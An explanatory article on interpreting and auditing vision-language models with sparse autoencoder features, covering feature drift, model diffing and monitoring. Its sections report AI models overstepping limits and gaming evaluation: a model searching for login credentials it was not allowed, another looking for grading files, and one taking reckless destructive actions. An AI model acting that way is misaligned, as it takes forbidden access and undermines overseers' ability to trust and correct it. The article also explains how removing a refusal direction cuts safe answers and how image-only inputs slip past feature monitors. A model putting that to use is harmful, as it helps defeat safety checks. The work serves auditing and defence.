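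Collecting the examples also takes a lot of computing time. Every image takes up 256 positions in Gemma 3, but Yang and colleagues estimate that in an unfavourable case, all 256 together provide no more information about a feature than one word in context. Computing activations for the roughly 1,000 features in a single graph took 20 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU. Their general collection of 28,000 images was not always enough. The features in the sea otter graph became much easier to interpret after they added 30 more pictures of sea otters. They could do this only because they already knew what the image showed.

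## How multimodal training changes the language model's features

Text-trained dictionaries already have labels, whereas joint dictionaries need new ones, and image features are hard to label. This is a good reason to keep the text-trained dictionary when inspecting a finished vision-language model. However, most developers also train the language model on images, which may make the existing labels unreliable even at text positions.

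### Dictionaries usually survive chat training

The same problem arises without images when developers turn a base model into a chat model. A dictionary trained on the base model usually reconstructs the chat model's activations well. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching the input from web text to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching from the base model's weights to the chat model's added only another 2 to 3%.

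However, base dictionaries do badly on a small number of activation vectors with very large norms, mostly at the marker that opens the sequence. They also fail on the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. They may also do badly on images, since image tokens often have activation vectors with very large norms, and training on images may change the weights more than chat training does.

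Good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the same features are active. Galichin and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same text and looked at the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17% of the total. For these they computed

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

where $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of active features. The ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each set, this means that the two versions had between about 18 and 67 in common. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift: the old directions are still useful, but they are active in different contexts.

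Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base model and the chat model, they listed the 64 features most active on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into one direction and removed it, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Doing the same with the base model's 64 features lowered it only to about 70%. The two lists may differ partly because the base model has no chat template, so the activations came from a different kind of token. Still, for most of the features that control refusal in the chat model, labels based on the base model might not mention harmful requests.

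Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar gap after much less training. He fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 logical inference examples and applied the unchanged Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to the model before and after. At layer 22, the activations before and after fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of 0.960, but the feature values had a cosine similarity of only 0.557.

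Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart and, if they have equal length, differ by 28% of that length. Because the detectors have thresholds, even a small change in input can switch a feature on or off. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2 is active at an input of 2.1 but gives zero at 1.9. Comparing activations alone can therefore miss large changes in which features are active.

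### From chat training to image training

Batra and colleagues tested how far this extends to images, using LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Such models can be trained in stages. For LLaVA-MORE, for example, Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025) first trained only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model, using 558,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the connector and the language model together on instructions about images. Only the second stage could change the language model's features.

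A changed feature may also be the result of ordinary chat training rather than image training. According to aimagelab's model list, *LLaVA-MORE* started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on the base version. Running the same comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without any image training, would separate the two causes.

### Model diffing step by step

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. The method of Batra and colleagues, MMDiff, does this through the dictionary. For each layer, they:

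1. took the public text-trained dictionary for the original language model;
2. ran the vision-language model on 50,000 pairs of images and questions from VQAv2, a standard collection, and saved the activations;
3. continued training the dictionary on these activations;
4. compared each feature's decoder direction before and after.

The comparison in the last step is a cosine:

$$c_f = \cos\left(v_f^{\text{before}},\, v_f^{\text{after}}\right)$$

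where $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$. A value near 1 means that the direction hardly moved. The comparison makes sense only if feature number 500 in the new dictionary is still the successor of feature number 500 in the old one. Batra and colleagues checked this for PaliGemma 2 by searching the whole old dictionary for the best match to each new feature, and found no features that had moved to a different number.

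The main alternative is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both versions of the model. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most features common to both models had directions in the two models with a cosine similarity near 1, but the rest were spread broadly across lower values.

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method that MMDiff extends. They wanted to find features behind a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves badly only when its prompt contains a trigger. Retraining a dictionary on such a model changes both the model and the data, so they retrained it in two orders, introducing the new data before the new model in one and after it in the other. They kept features that rotated strongly in the last step of both orders. A judge model linked 12% of these to the bad behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly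 chosen features.

They then repeated the experiment with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the bad behaviour, but the judge still linked 17% of its rotated features to it, compared with 3% of random ones. The new data alone had rotated these features. Steering with them did not produce the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but gives false positives, so a causal test is needed to rule them out.

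MMDiff always changes the model and the data together, so some features may rotate only because questions about pictures use words differently from web pages. To control for this, a researcher could retrain the text dictionary on the original language model's activations for the same questions, without the images. Batra and colleagues don't report this control, so rotation alone is weak evidence that image training changed a feature.

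### Training at text positions, image tokens or both

Batra and colleagues retrained the dictionaries in three ways: on text positions only, on image-token positions only, and on the full sequence. They also trained one from a random start on the full sequence. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, an earlier study by largely the same group, give the results for LLaVA-MORE:

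| Training positions | Average FVU across layers | FVU in the worst layer | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text positions | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Full sequence | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Image-token positions | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Full sequence, random start | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

The text-position dictionary fitted best with a tenth of the data, and its directions stayed close to the originals in every layer. The directions of the image-only and full-sequence dictionaries rotated a lot in the early layers and much less in deeper ones. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' results on a frozen Gemma model, where image tokens fitted text features only in later layers.

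An FVU of 0.005 is very low, perhaps partly because the text was easy to reconstruct. The 3.2 million tokens average about 64 per example, but a typical VQAv2 question has fewer than ten words, so most of the text positions probably contain the fixed wording of the prompt template. Where that wording comes before the image, its activations are identical in every example. FVU measured only on the words of the question and answer would better indicate how the dictionary performs in use.

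The FVU before any retraining is more useful to someone with an unmodified text-trained dictionary. Naghashyar and colleagues report only that the error at text positions starts slightly higher in the very first layers and then falls almost immediately. This suggests that the old dictionary already fit text positions fairly well, but an exact figure for each layer would be more informative.

Batra and colleagues use the text-position dictionaries for all their later analyses. This choice makes sense for studying the language model, because the words of the question can receive image content through attention while their activations stay close to those of ordinary text. However, the results don't describe features at image tokens.

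### How many features changed

To count as adapted, a feature has to meet two conditions. Its cosine with the original must be in the lowest quarter, and its average squared activation on inputs with images, which Batra and colleagues call visual energy, must exceed a small cutoff. They then look for features related to a particular task among the adapted ones. These are their counts for spatial relations:

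| Model | All features | Adapted | Share | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 1 million | 51,000 | 5% | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 420,000 | 85,000 | 20% | about 1,400 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 918,000 | 123,000 | 13% | about 2,800 |

The last figure is an estimate from a sample of 400 candidates.

The shares depend heavily on the cutoff. It always selects the most rotated quarter of the features, even if training barely moved any of them, so the adapted share can never exceed 25%. The shares differ between models because different fractions of that quarter pass the activity test, about a fifth in LLaVA-MORE, four fifths in PaliGemma 2 and half in InternVL3.5-2B. The dictionaries also differ in type and size. The shares are therefore not evidence that image training changed PaliGemma 2 four times as much as LLaVA-MORE.

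The name "visual energy" is also misleading. Naghashyar and colleagues explain that they compute it at text positions, because the dictionary was made for those. A feature that responds to the word "colour" in a question can have high visual energy even if the picture doesn't affect it. The measure doesn't compare activity with and without an image, so it can't establish that a feature is more active when an image is present.

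In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff for the lowest quarter is a cosine of 0.881, or an angle of about 28 degrees. At that angle, the old direction still accounts for 78% of the new direction's squared length. Some of the rotation is also random. When Batra and colleagues retrained eight layers with a different random seed, the two versions of a feature had an average cosine of 0.93. If the random errors in the two runs are independent, each run is about 15 degrees from the direction they share. Randomness alone would not push an average feature past the cutoff. But about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between runs, and some of those probably count as adapted only because of randomness. The ten most important spatial features were much more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between runs.

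Batra and colleagues use a different classification, in which 96.4% of PaliGemma 2's features are preserved, 3.4% are rotated and 0.2% are new. About 20% of all features are adapted, so most adapted features must also count as preserved. "Adapted" here means rotated more than most features, and the change may be modest.

The high preserved share is not entirely good news for the old labels, because a feature can also keep its direction for lack of data. The training signal for a decoder direction is

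$$\frac{\partial\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\partial v_f} = -2\,f_f(x)\,(x-\hat{x})$$

where $f_f(x)$ is the activation of feature $f$. If the feature is never active during retraining, this is always zero and the direction stays where it was. Nearly half of the features had zero visual energy on the VQAv2 examples. Their cosines may be close to 1 whatever image training did to the model, because the data never tested them.

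### Removing spatial features

To find spatial features, Batra and colleagues compared questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" with general questions about pictures. They kept features that were active clearly more often on the spatial questions, then replaced those questions with neutral ones and dropped any feature that became inactive. About 60% of the features passed this filter. However, the neutral prompts included "Describe how the items are arranged", which is still about space. The filter therefore removes features that depend on words like "left", but not features that respond to questions about position in general.

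They then removed each selected direction at the text positions in every layer and tested the model on the VSR statements about pictures. Removing a top feature lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B. Accuracy on general questions never changed by more than 1.5 points. The largest drop, 30.6 points, came from removing a PaliGemma 2 feature for "right side of".

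Batra and colleagues got these numbers by testing each feature on a subset of VSR built from the examples that activated it most, so its effect on spatial questions in general is probably smaller. For LLaVA-MORE, the subsets had between 94 and 846 statements. In the smallest, a single answer changes the score by about one percentage point.

The choice of features clearly matters, as the results for PaliGemma 2 show:

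| How the features were selected | Change on VSR | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from the same layers | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Same, and still active on neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All three conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

If the selection doesn't require features to be adapted, removing them damages the model in general. Using rotation and visual energy together therefore helps find features with specific effects, though each is a poor measure by itself.

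Batra and colleagues report that removing LLaVA-MORE's spatial features hardly affected performance on VSR statements about non-spatial relations, such as who wears or holds something. Naghashyar and colleagues give the same figures as a control for the same spatial features, but describe them as the effect of removing random features from the same layer. At most one description can be right, so it is unclear which control the LLaVA-MORE figures represent. The results on general questions still support the claim that the features are specific.

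Adding the directions works less well than removing them. On PaliGemma 2, steering with one spatial feature raised VSR accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and steering with all ten raised it by 3.7. A standard steering vector, the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples, raised it by 9.0 points. Combining a feature with such vectors at several layers raised it by 12.6. The features seem to be part of how the model handles spatial relations, but the dictionary misses much of what improves accuracy. The same search also found features for unsafe content and for text in pictures.

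### Did image training create these features?

To find out when the spatial features became important, Batra and colleagues removed the same directions in a version of PaliGemma 2 from before instruction tuning. The average drop in VSR score was 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 after. Removing the feature for "right side of" lowered the score by 2.1 points before tuning and 30.6 after, while removing the one for "ahead of" lowered it by 10.3 both times. Removing either of two other features slightly raised the score before tuning and clearly lowered it after.

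Batra and colleagues conclude that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares two stages of a multimodal model rather than a text model with a multimodal one. The earlier version already had a vision encoder and a projector. They also took the directions from a dictionary for the later version and chose the ten with the largest effects there, which favours a larger effect after tuning. If the earlier version was worse at VSR to begin with, it also had less accuracy to lose.

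To test for inheritance directly, a researcher could describe simple scenes in words to the original Gemma-2-2B, ask whether one object is to the right of another, and remove the same directions. If accuracy fell, the model was already using them for spatial relations before it processed any images.

Naghashyar and colleagues provide better evidence that the features depend on the picture, by tracing how image content reaches them in LLaVA-MORE. They ran the model once normally and once with every image token replaced by an average one. They then used gradients to estimate how much each attention head contributed to the change in a spatial feature at the text positions. A few heads in the middle layers scored far higher than the rest, and one in layer 13 was among them for "in front of", "at the back of" and "on top of". That head attended to relevant parts of the pictures, while low-scoring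 heads did not.

This fits the attention-blocking experiments on LLaVA-1.5, in which details about the objects in a question reached the question's words around layer 10. Adapted features are also most common in the middle layers. But the scores are linear estimates, and an attention map shows where a head takes information from but not what it passes on. A direct test would be to disable the high-scoring heads and check whether the spatial features become inactive.

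### Why the dictionary trained from scratch failed

Batra and colleagues picked ten spatial features from their random-start dictionary for LLaVA-MORE, all from layer 5. These features were always active and had almost no causal effect. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that finding causally important features requires a comparison with the original dictionary.

A simpler explanation is that the random-start dictionary in the comparison above may have learned poor features, if both experiments used the same dictionary. It trained on 31.6 million tokens, whereas public dictionaries typically train on hundreds of millions or billions. It also trained on the full sequence, in which about nine in ten tokens are image tokens, while the MMDiff features came from text positions.

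The selection method also failed. Many features tied for the highest score because they were active on every spatial example, and the ten candidates came from this group. Excluding features that are active on nearly everything, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet, might have produced better candidates. The result is good evidence that starting from a text dictionary is efficient when data is limited, but it doesn't establish that a well-trained multimodal dictionary would lack spatial features.

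### Which old labels to trust

Batra and colleagues compare directions, but a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on both the detector and the activations it receives. So a label can become inaccurate even when the cosine similarity is high. For example, the refusal features became active in new contexts in the chat model, although the dictionary had not changed. A low cosine similarity is a reason to check the label, but it doesn't prove the label is wrong, since a feature can rotate by 28 degrees and still respond to the same thing.

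A label is safest when its feature is active on the same passages before and after image training and the model is used on text alone. At text positions that follow an image, the label should be treated as a hypothesis, especially if the feature has rotated or its role depends on the chat format. Neither Batra and colleagues nor Naghashyar and colleagues report how many old labels still fit a random sample of features, so there is no good estimate of the overall error rate.

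An auditor can check a single label in four steps:

1. Run the same documents through the original language model and the vision-language model, without images, and compare where the feature is active.
2. Collect prompts with images, some that activate the feature at text positions and some that don't, and test whether a judge model can sort them using only the old label.
3. Keep the question fixed and change the picture, to find out whether the feature responds to the image or to the words.
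4. Remove the feature's direction and measure the effect on questions that fit the label and on questions that don't, with a random direction as a control.

The choice of negative examples matters in the second step. Naghashyar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new labels for their spatial features and tested them against random VQAv2 questions. One label, for the direction something faces, had an F1 score of 0.8. But few random questions concern direction, so a vaguer label such as "spatial relations" might have scored nearly as well. Negative examples involving "beside" and "behind" would better test whether the feature responds only to "facing".

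A label that fails only on prompts with images can still be used for text, but the feature needs a separate description for multimodal prompts. If the label also fails on text-only documents, retraining the dictionary won't fix it, because the feature's meaning may change even though its number stays the same. Labels that pass tests at text positions still need separate tests at image tokens, where the same detector receives very different vectors.

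## What this means for auditing multimodal systems

Even if an auditor has found suitable features and checked their labels, the absence of active features on an input with images does not easily show that the model represented nothing worrying. The auditor would also have to show that the features would have been active if the model had represented something worrying.

### Five assumptions behind an all-clear

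Suppose the auditor is inspecting a chat assistant that accepts photographs, and the concern is help with making weapons. A user sends a photograph of a partly built weapon and asks, "What is the next step?" The auditor runs a text-trained dictionary on the activations, and no feature with a label about weapons is active. To conclude that the model did not represent the weapon, the auditor has to assume that:

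1. the dictionary has a feature for the concern;
2. the feature is active when the concern arrives as an image;
3. the auditor is monitoring the positions and layers where it would be active;
4. its label is still right for this model;
5. whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct is harmless.

The dictionary probably has a feature for weapons in general, since people often write about them, but it is less likely to have one for a rare type of weapon. The danger may also come from a combination of harmless things, such as a photograph of cleaning products and a question about mixing them. The dictionary could describe both parts correctly without having a feature for the danger.

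The most doubtful assumption at image-token positions is that the feature is active on images. In the Gemma model with an ordinary projector, the matching rate apparently averaged only about 20% across layers. A label for anything visible counts as a match, so this rate doesn't measure how often a feature for one particular concern is active.

Positions are easier to choose well than layers, because the auditor can monitor both the image tokens and the text positions that receive image content from them. The SAE used to monitor Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, according to the system card (safety report) published in April 2026. Anything the model represents only in earlier layers would not show up there.

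Training on images can make feature labels unreliable, and other training can have a similar effect. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A feature that promoted a behaviour in one version might not promote it in the next.

Auditors have little reason to assume the unreconstructed part is harmless. Even on text, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained share can be much larger at image tokens. For a photograph of a weapon, the missing part might include exactly how the pieces fit together, which people rarely write down.

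An all-clear is reliable only if all five assumptions hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. For image inputs, 90% seems high for at least two of them.

### Why a positive finding is easier to support

A positive finding needs only one feature to be active for the right reason on one input, and the auditor can check this by looking at the input. Most published tests of features are also designed for this kind of claim. For each of their example features, Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Neither test measures how often the feature is inactive when the concept is present, which an auditor needs to know before reporting that a concept is absent.

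A hypothetical feature shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it is active on 95% of text inputs that contain the concern and on 60% of such image inputs. In both modalities it is also active on 1% of harmless inputs. When the feature is active, the odds that the concern is present rise by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{concern})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

and when it is inactive, they fall by a factor of

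$$\frac{P(\text{inactive}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(\text{inactive}\mid\text{concern})}$$

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Active feature multiplies the odds by | 95 | 60 |
| Inactive feature divides the odds by | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The feature's weakness on images makes negative findings much less reliable but has little effect on positive ones. If one input in 100 contains the concern, an inactive feature lowers the chance that the concern is present to about one in 2,000 for text, but only to about one in 250 for images.

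Positive findings on images are less reliable when long image-token vectors activate features by accident. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 1%, an active feature would multiply the odds by only 6. The auditor can still review the flagged inputs and discard the false alarms, but there are usually far too many inputs with no active feature to review.

An active feature is also only limited evidence of how a model will behave. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into safety-related features, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. Similarly, a weapons feature that activates on a photograph from a museum is working correctly, and its activation doesn't show that the model would help anyone build a weapon.

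### How a text-only validation hides misses

Suppose the auditor validated the same feature on text alone, found that it catches 95% of cases, and then used it on a service that also accepts images. Among 1,000 inputs that contain the concern, 700 are text and 300 are images:

| | Cases | Share missed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| Images | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 15.5% | 155 |

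The text-only validation predicts 50 misses, less than a third of the actual number. Images make up 30% of the cases but 77% of the misses.

If $s$ is the share of cases that arrive as images, the overall miss rate is

$$m = 0.05\,(1-s) + 0.40\,s = 0.05 + 0.35\,s$$

Adding a few images to the validation set would barely reveal the problem. With 5% images, the measured miss rate would be 6.75%, close to the text result. The miss rate in use can also rise when users start sending more screenshots, even if the model and dictionary stay the same. Someone who knows about the weakness can send only images, and the feature then misses 40% of their attempts.

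### Harm that only the picture reveals

To measure the image miss rate, an auditor needs cases where the picture is what makes the input harmful. Many test sets lack such cases, because the accompanying text gives the harm away. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, checked four existing collections by having a safety model, LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision, judge each image-text pair and then the text alone:

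| Collection | Harmful as a pair | Harmful as a pair and from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV (original requests) | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| Harmbench-mm | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

A judge that made little use of the pictures would also produce gaps this small. But a training experiment supports the same conclusion. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text examples alone, its share of safe responses rose from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe. Training on images and text together worked about as well. A feature that responds only to harmful words could therefore score well on these collections, and an auditor might mistake the score for evidence that the feature responds to images.

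Their replacement, VLSBench, has 2,241 image-question pairs in six categories, and the questions are harmless on their own. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions in neutral terms and paired them with collected or generated pictures. They then used a model and human reviewers to remove pairs that didn't match or were safe. In one example, a picture of drugs and syringes comes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment".

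Batra and colleagues used VLSBench to find safety features in PaliGemma 2, with the dictionaries they had retrained at text positions. They identified 1,061 candidates and picked a top feature for each category. They then removed its direction at the text positions in every layer, and a judge model assessed whether the response still engaged with the unsafe request. The share of responses that did is the attack success rate. These are the changes, in percentage points:

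| Category | Attack success rate | Accuracy on general questions | Unsafe responses to harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | −28.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Erotic content | −26.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Privacy | −26.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Violence | −24.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hate | −21.1 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Illegal activity | −18.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

The average fall across all the candidates was 9.7 points. This is a better guide to a typical safety feature than the six in the table, because those are the best of a large set.

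The two controls don't rule out general damage to the model. The general questions need only a yes or no, so a model could still answer them after losing the ability to write a useful longer response. The harmless inputs test whether removing a feature causes unsafe responses, so an incoherent response would pass. General damage is a real possibility because removing some of the candidate features did make the model's output collapse, and Batra and colleagues had to filter those out afterwards. Removing random features would show how much of the fall comes from general damage, but they report this control only for spatial features, not for safety features.

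Even without such damage, a lower attack success rate can have more than one cause. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with a feature for unsafe and risky code, in an episode where the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Subtracting the feature and adding a moderate amount of it both reduced the credential search. Subtracting it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, without considering the risky action, while adding it made the model more likely to recognise the action as unsafe and refuse. Similarly, PaliGemma 2 may respond less harmfully because it refuses, or because it can no longer interpret the request.

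The more troubling result for auditing is that the safety features depend little on the picture. When Batra and colleagues replaced only the image, the features' average activation fell by just 4.2% with another picture from the same test set and by 8.6% with random pixels. The first replacement is a weak test because the new picture may be harmful too. With random pixels, though, neither the image nor the VLSBench question is harmful on its own, yet the features kept over 90% of their average activation. The features clearly affect how the model responds to unsafe requests, but their average activation would be a poor detector of harmful pictures.

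The study also doesn't report how many harmful inputs each feature misses. It gives only odds ratios comparing the share of tokens on which a feature is active in harmful and ordinary inputs. These are between about 4 and 9 for the top six features. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens in ordinary inputs, an odds ratio of 8 means it is active on about 7.5% of tokens in harmful ones. Those could be a few tokens in every harmful input or many tokens in a small number of them.

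### Reading text in pictures

Harmful content can also enter as writing inside a picture, as in some SafeBench examples. In PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues found 1,070 features related to reading such text and tested five of the top ones on OCRBench, which measures how well models read text in images. Removing one feature at a time lowered accuracy in the matching category by 10 to 28 points, averaging 16.9. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points on general questions and 1.8 points on questions that don't involve reading.

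These features depend on the picture more than the safety features do. Their average activation fell by 16.6% when the picture was swapped and by 28.7% when it was replaced with random pixels. In a multiple-choice version of the test, a standard steering vector raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and the full method, which adds a feature's direction and steers at several layers, raised it by 4.0. One of the five features accounts for about 85% of the full method's advantage over the standard vector, so the average is weak evidence about the other four.

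Like the safety results, the reading results come from one model, use dictionaries retrained on multimodal data, and lack a random-feature control. They also concern the model's ability to read, not what the writing is about, so an auditor would still need to know whether a text-trained feature for explosives is active when the word "explosives" appears on a sign in a photograph. This is easy to test, because a program can turn any text example into an image.

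### What published audits cover

Developers already use these tools in safety assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic listed SAE features among the practical tools it had tried in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

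The monitoring of Mythos Preview is a more detailed example. Anthropic wrote a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and used contrasting pairs of examples to find features for them. It then sampled transcripts during training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. Staff reviewed the most concerning groups.

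This is a sensible way to find problems. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be graded. But the procedure doesn't measure how many problems it misses, because nobody reviews the transcripts below the threshold.

In describing the method, Anthropic does not say whether the dictionary's training data, the calibration set or the monitored transcripts included images. One flagged episode took place in a web browser, so the model may have received screenshots, but this is only a guess. Image coverage matters for current systems because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements in its newest models. Without knowing whether images were included, outsiders have no basis for extending a negative result to image inputs.

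Anthropic words negative results carefully in the Mythos Preview card. It writes of the search for credentials that neither the SAE features nor a second tool, which describes activations in words, "provide clear evidence" that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong. This leaves open whether the model knew. The same wording would suit image inputs, provided the auditor also reported how often the features catch known cases.

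### Checks an auditor can run

The most informative check uses matched pairs, with the same concern once as text and once as a picture. Suppose an auditor builds 200 such pairs with identical neutral questions and gets these counts:

| | Active on the picture | Inactive on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the text | 115 | 75 |
| Inactive on the text | 5 | 5 |

As in the earlier example, the feature detects the concern in 95% of the text versions and 60% of the pictures. In 75 pairs, it responds to the text but not to the picture. The dictionary therefore has a suitable feature for these cases, and the problem lies in how the image content reaches it. If more pairs were in the bottom row, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the feature is too narrow.

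Before counting misses, the auditor should run a safety judge on each question without its picture and discard any that reveal the harm. The auditor should also ask the model to describe each picture. If it can't recognise the weapon, an inactive feature is correct. If this explains 20 of the 80 missed pictures, for example, the feature missed 60 of the 180 pictures the model recognised, or 33% instead of 40%. A model may leave out something it has recognised, though, so the auditor should report both figures.

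The number of pictures limits what the auditor can claim. With 200 pictures, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points. To support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the feature would have to catch 59 out of 59 pictures.

When an auditor keeps the question fixed and swaps the picture, the harmless replacement should show a similar scene, such as a toolbox instead of a weapon on the same kind of workbench. If the feature is active on 60% of the harmful pictures and 45% of the replacements, the harmful content accounts for only 15 percentage points, and most of the apparent detection comes from something else.

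Error rates should be separate for image tokens, text positions after an image, and text in inputs without images. One reason is that an image has so many positions. If a feature is active by accident at one position in 1,000, independently each time, a 12-token question has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. For an image with 576 tokens, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{576}\approx 44\%$$

Using a single threshold for all transcripts can make an auditor miss problems in text. Suppose 30% of the transcripts in a calibration set contain images, and the highest scores all come from accidental activations on image tokens. A threshold that flags the top 1% of all transcripts then flags about 3% of those with images and none of those without. Before comparing catch rates, the auditor needs separate thresholds for text and image positions, each set to give the same false-alarm rate per transcript.

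The dictionary's reconstruction error can be a warning sign. The auditor should first subtract the average error for images to remove any constant offset. For each type of position, the auditor would then compare the remaining error, relative to the variance, with its usual range on text. If the error is far outside that range and no worrying feature is active, the input should go into a third category, "not assessed", instead of counting as clean. If most images fall into this category, the dictionary is unsuitable for clearing image inputs at those positions.

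Finally, the auditor can train a probe, a linear classifier on the model's activations, to separate harmful pictures from harmless ones. The auditor should then compare the probe with the dictionary feature on new pictures, using the same false-alarm rate for both. If the probe catches 90% of the harmful pictures and the feature catches 60%, the activations contain information about the harmful content that the feature misses, so an inactive feature is poor evidence that the model did not represent that content. If both do badly, the information may be absent, or it may be in a form that a linear classifier can't find.

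Some of the pictures in VLSBench come from an image generator, so a probe trained to distinguish them from ordinary photographs might learn to recognise generated images rather than harmful content. To avoid this, the harmless examples need to come from the same sources as the harmful ones.

Training a probe also requires labelled pictures of the concern, so a probe can't replace a dictionary for finding problems nobody has thought of. The dictionary's miss rate for such problems is unknown, because measuring it would require examples of them.
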